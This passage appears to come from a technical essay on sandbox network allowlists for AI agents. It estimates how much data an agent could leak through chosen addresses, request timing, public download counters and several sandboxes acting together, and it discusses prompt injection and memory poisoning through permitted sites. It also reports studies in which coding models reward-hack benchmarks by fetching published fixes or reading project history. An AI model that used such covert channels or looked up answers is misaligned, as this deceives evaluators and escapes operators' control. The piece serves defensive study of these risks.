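| One of 2 addresses | 1 | 10.8 kB | 1.8 kB |
| One of 32 addresses | 5 | 54 kB | 9 kB |
| One of 1,024 addresses | 10 | 108 kB | 18 kB |
| One of 1,048,576 addresses | 20 | 216 kB | 36 kB |
| 100 characters of text, each from a set of 64 | 600 | 6.48 MB | 1.08 MB |

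Cutting the list of permitted addresses from 1,024 to 32 removes 97% of the entries but only halves the information the agent can send with each request. Allowing free text increases that amount much more. If a rule permits any address that begins in a certain way, the agent can write the rest, as it does when it types words into a search page. Each such request can carry as much information as 60 choices from the list of 1,024.

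The formula covers only the choice of address. A request body can also carry information, often much more of it. A single one-megabyte upload carries more than the 1,024-address channel could in nine days at one request a second. Headers can also carry information if the agent controls them.

The agent can also send information through the timing of its requests. If it can make at most one request each second, to any of N permitted addresses, it has N + 1 options, because it can also make none. The extra option adds little capacity when N is 1,024, but when N is 1 it raises the capacity from zero to one bit a second. An observer who can measure shorter intervals may receive more.

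Sandboxes can also split a message between them, so r must include requests from all of them. A thousand sandboxes, each making ten requests a minute, could send up to 18 MB a day.

Most real channels would fall well short of these limits because the observer has to tell the requests apart. Someone watching encrypted traffic may see which sites the agent visits but not which pages, and a site's owner sees only visits to that site. Requests from other users can obscure the message. The sender and receiver also have to share a code. An agent that leaks something by accident has no code, but an attacker could supply one in planted instructions.

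A stored copy of the web removes this channel because nobody outside can see the requests. However, the agent's use of the server might still be detectable from other sandboxes, as OpenAI's testers found. The agent's final answer also leaves the sandbox, since producing it is the purpose of the run.

### Everything on a permitted site

An allowlist usually names sites, but a task needs particular operations on them. Houlamy and colleagues call this a "semantic gap". They don't claim that SplitBench, their grading system, prevents misuse of a permitted service. An agent could read a published solution on such a service, or store data there for a later run to collect. They compared eight evaluation frameworks, including their own, and found none that fully prevents agents from misusing their access.

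Users supply much of the content on a large site, so an operator who permits the site also admits material from anyone with an account. Docker warns that agents could use such material on sites like github.com to carry data out, and tells customers to allow only domains they trust with their data. That standard is hard to meet even for a customer who trusts GitHub as a company, because attackers can open accounts there too.

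Even so, the Balanced setting in Docker's agent sandboxes permits code-hosting sites, because programmers constantly need them. Docker also cautions that some default entries are very broad. For example, `*.googleapis.com` covers many Google services besides its AI services, so customers should review the list and remove what they don't need.

Decrypting traffic limits what it can carry only if the proxy's rules use what decryption reveals. In the experimental version from early 2026, Docker's proxy decrypted most web traffic by default, partly to add credentials, but its filter restricted only the destination and didn't inspect the contents.

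Some sites also run programs for their users, and these programs can contact other sites for an agent. A program on Hugging Face did this for OpenAI's agents in May 2026. A service that translates web pages can create a similar opening without anyone installing a program, because it fetches addresses that users give it.

Rules that permit only GET requests don't always prevent an agent from changing data, since a server may act on such a request. For example, a link in an email may confirm a subscription or cancel an order as soon as a program opens it. An agent that follows every link on an account page could therefore change the account while trying only to read it.

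Even a plain download can change a public counter. If a software registry publishes download counts for each package, an agent could encode a message in its downloads, and someone with no access to the registry's logs could read it from the totals. Other people's downloads would add noise, but the agent could reduce it by choosing a package that hardly anyone uses.

### Instructions and answers in the replies

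The capacity formula gives an upper limit on the data that requests can send out, but a single request can bring back megabytes. Some of that material may be hostile. Besides prompt injection, Tran and colleagues describe attacks that put false information into an agent's long-term memory, where it can affect later tasks.

An attacker can plant instructions for the agent on any permitted site that accepts posts. If the instructions are to publish private data on the same site, the attack needs only one entry on the allowlist. The proxy's log would show an agent reading from and writing to a site it was allowed to use.

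Permitted traffic can carry answers to tests even without an attacker. Many programming tests use real bugs that have since been fixed, so the solutions are already public. For example, the Go library server that Zarov and colleagues had to permit for Avalon-M1's training served later versions of the project under repair, including changes that had never been given a version number. Copies under other owners' names carried the same version labels as the original.

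The Go tasks were part of a larger set, SWE-rebench V2. Zarov and colleagues audited that set and found that network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

Liu and colleagues measured how quickly training can spread this kind of behaviour. The answers were in each project's recorded history, which was already inside the sandbox, so no proxy could have blocked them. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model without removing that history. At step 10 of training, about 5% of attempts looked beyond the task's starting point in the history. By step 200, 99% did. Looking added 0.30 to the average reward, where a solved task normally earned 1.

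Repeatedly shuffling which attempts counted as having looked showed that chance would produce a difference this large less than once in 10,000 times. A permitted website that held the answers would create the same incentive to look. The behaviour might spread more slowly there, because finding the right page can take more work than searching a local history.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested a larger model on problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. They compared 60 attempts with both the history and the network open to 60 attempts with both closed.

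| | History and network open | Both closed |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 60 | 60 |
| Solved | 39 (65%) | 30 (50%) |
| Cheated | 19 | 0 |
| Found the correct change in the history | 17 | 0 |
| Fetched source code over the network | 7 | 0 |

Some attempts used both routes. With so few attempts, chance could account for much of the difference in scores, but the transcripts show the cheating directly. The model solved only nine fewer problems when both routes were closed, so it could probably have solved many of the others honestly.

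A nine-billion-parameter model cheated much less in the same open conditions. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are better at finding shortcuts. But when they trained a model of the same size, nearly all its attempts used a shortcut by the end. A low rate of cheating before training is therefore weak evidence that the rate will stay low after it.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, ran a larger audit. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that in 63% of its successful SWE-bench Pro solutions, the model Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the results, 57% of the cheating involved finding the accepted fix online, and 9% used the project's history.

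Closing both routes reduced Opus's score from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's score fell much less than the 63% figure might suggest, so it too could evidently solve many of the problems it had looked up. An AI judge classified the attempts from their transcripts, without knowing which had succeeded. It may have misread some, but the change in scores doesn't depend on its judgement.

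Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how staff at the company, which trains coding models, noticed the problem. One training run's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, but scores on other benchmarks didn't improve similarly. The agent had been finding solutions in the project histories.

Leaked answers do more lasting damage in training than in a test. A researcher can block the leak and rerun a test, but Liu and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to look up answers has to be retrained.

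### Limiting the flow

An operator can permit complete addresses instead of whole sites, and refuse requests in which the agent writes part of the address. By the figures in the table of capacities, this would reduce what each request can carry from 600 bits to 10. It also excludes most of the site's unwanted content. Houlamy and colleagues suggest rules for individual requests as a future improvement to SplitBench, although the proxy would then have to decrypt traffic. Someone also has to work out in advance which pages each task needs.

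Blocking the known sources of an answer takes less work but leaves more gaps. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding each project's history and blocking five GitHub host names, and warns that these fixes may not be comprehensive. Other sites may hold the same code. The block was also set inside the container, so an agent with administrator rights could change it.

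Access can also depend on the stage of the task. On SWE-bench Pro, Liu and colleagues block the network while the agent works and provide a package proxy only when the tests run. By then the agent has stopped, but its code runs as part of the tests and might still make requests. SplitBench gives the test environment no network access, which prevents such requests but rules out tasks whose tests need a connection.

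A rate limit that halves the number of requests also halves the amount of data they can carry out. But ordinary work comes in bursts. Installing one library may take dozens of requests in a few seconds, while a limit strict enough to make leaking a 256-bit key take a full day would allow about one request an hour to an address on the list of 1,024. It is better to keep such a key out of the sandbox, as a relay does. Rate limits are more useful for protecting large collections of data, and they do almost nothing to keep answers out, because one reply may contain the whole solution.

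To hide timing as well, the proxy could send requests on a fixed schedule and add dummy requests whenever the agent had nothing to send. This is a network version of Lampson's pointless disk activity. The schedule would delay the agent, and the dummy requests would put a useless load on other people's servers.

Content inspection can catch a known password in a request, or a large upload that the task doesn't call for. It works badly if the agent has encrypted or reworded the secret. An agent can also encode a message in its choice of which permitted pages to visit. Inspecting requests one at a time can't reveal this message, since each request is an ordinary visit. A program that studied the whole series of requests might notice an odd pattern, but the agent could make its visits look like normal browsing, which would limit how much it could send.

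Tran and colleagues want inspection to consider a message's setting as well as its text. They build on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which judges a transfer of information by the norms of the situation. Medical details may be appropriate in a health application but not in a request to a restaurant-booking service. In their proposed design, a component outside the agent checks the sender, the recipient, the task and labels on the data, then allows the message, removes part of it or blocks it.

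This could catch an honest agent that shares too much with an approved site. But it works only if the labels are right and stay with the information when the agent summarises it in new words. Tran and colleagues offer the design as a starting point for research.

A registry snapshot from before the fix keeps leaked answers out more reliably than a list of forbidden projects. But the operator needs a suitable date for each task, and old packages may contain security flaws that later versions repair. If the snapshot is on an outside server, the AI system could still send information out in its requests, which the server's owner could see.

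A snapshot also can't remove what a model learned in earlier training. Of the 64 adversarial attempts that passed SplitBench's tests without solving the task, 12 relied only on public answers that the model had remembered or found online. Zarov and colleagues saw possible signs of memory in a cricket-betting task, where the agents won 61.8% of their bets, against the 57.5% implied by the market's odds. They slightly altered the historical storms in a simulation of catastrophe insurance so that the model couldn't recognise a season and recall what had happened.
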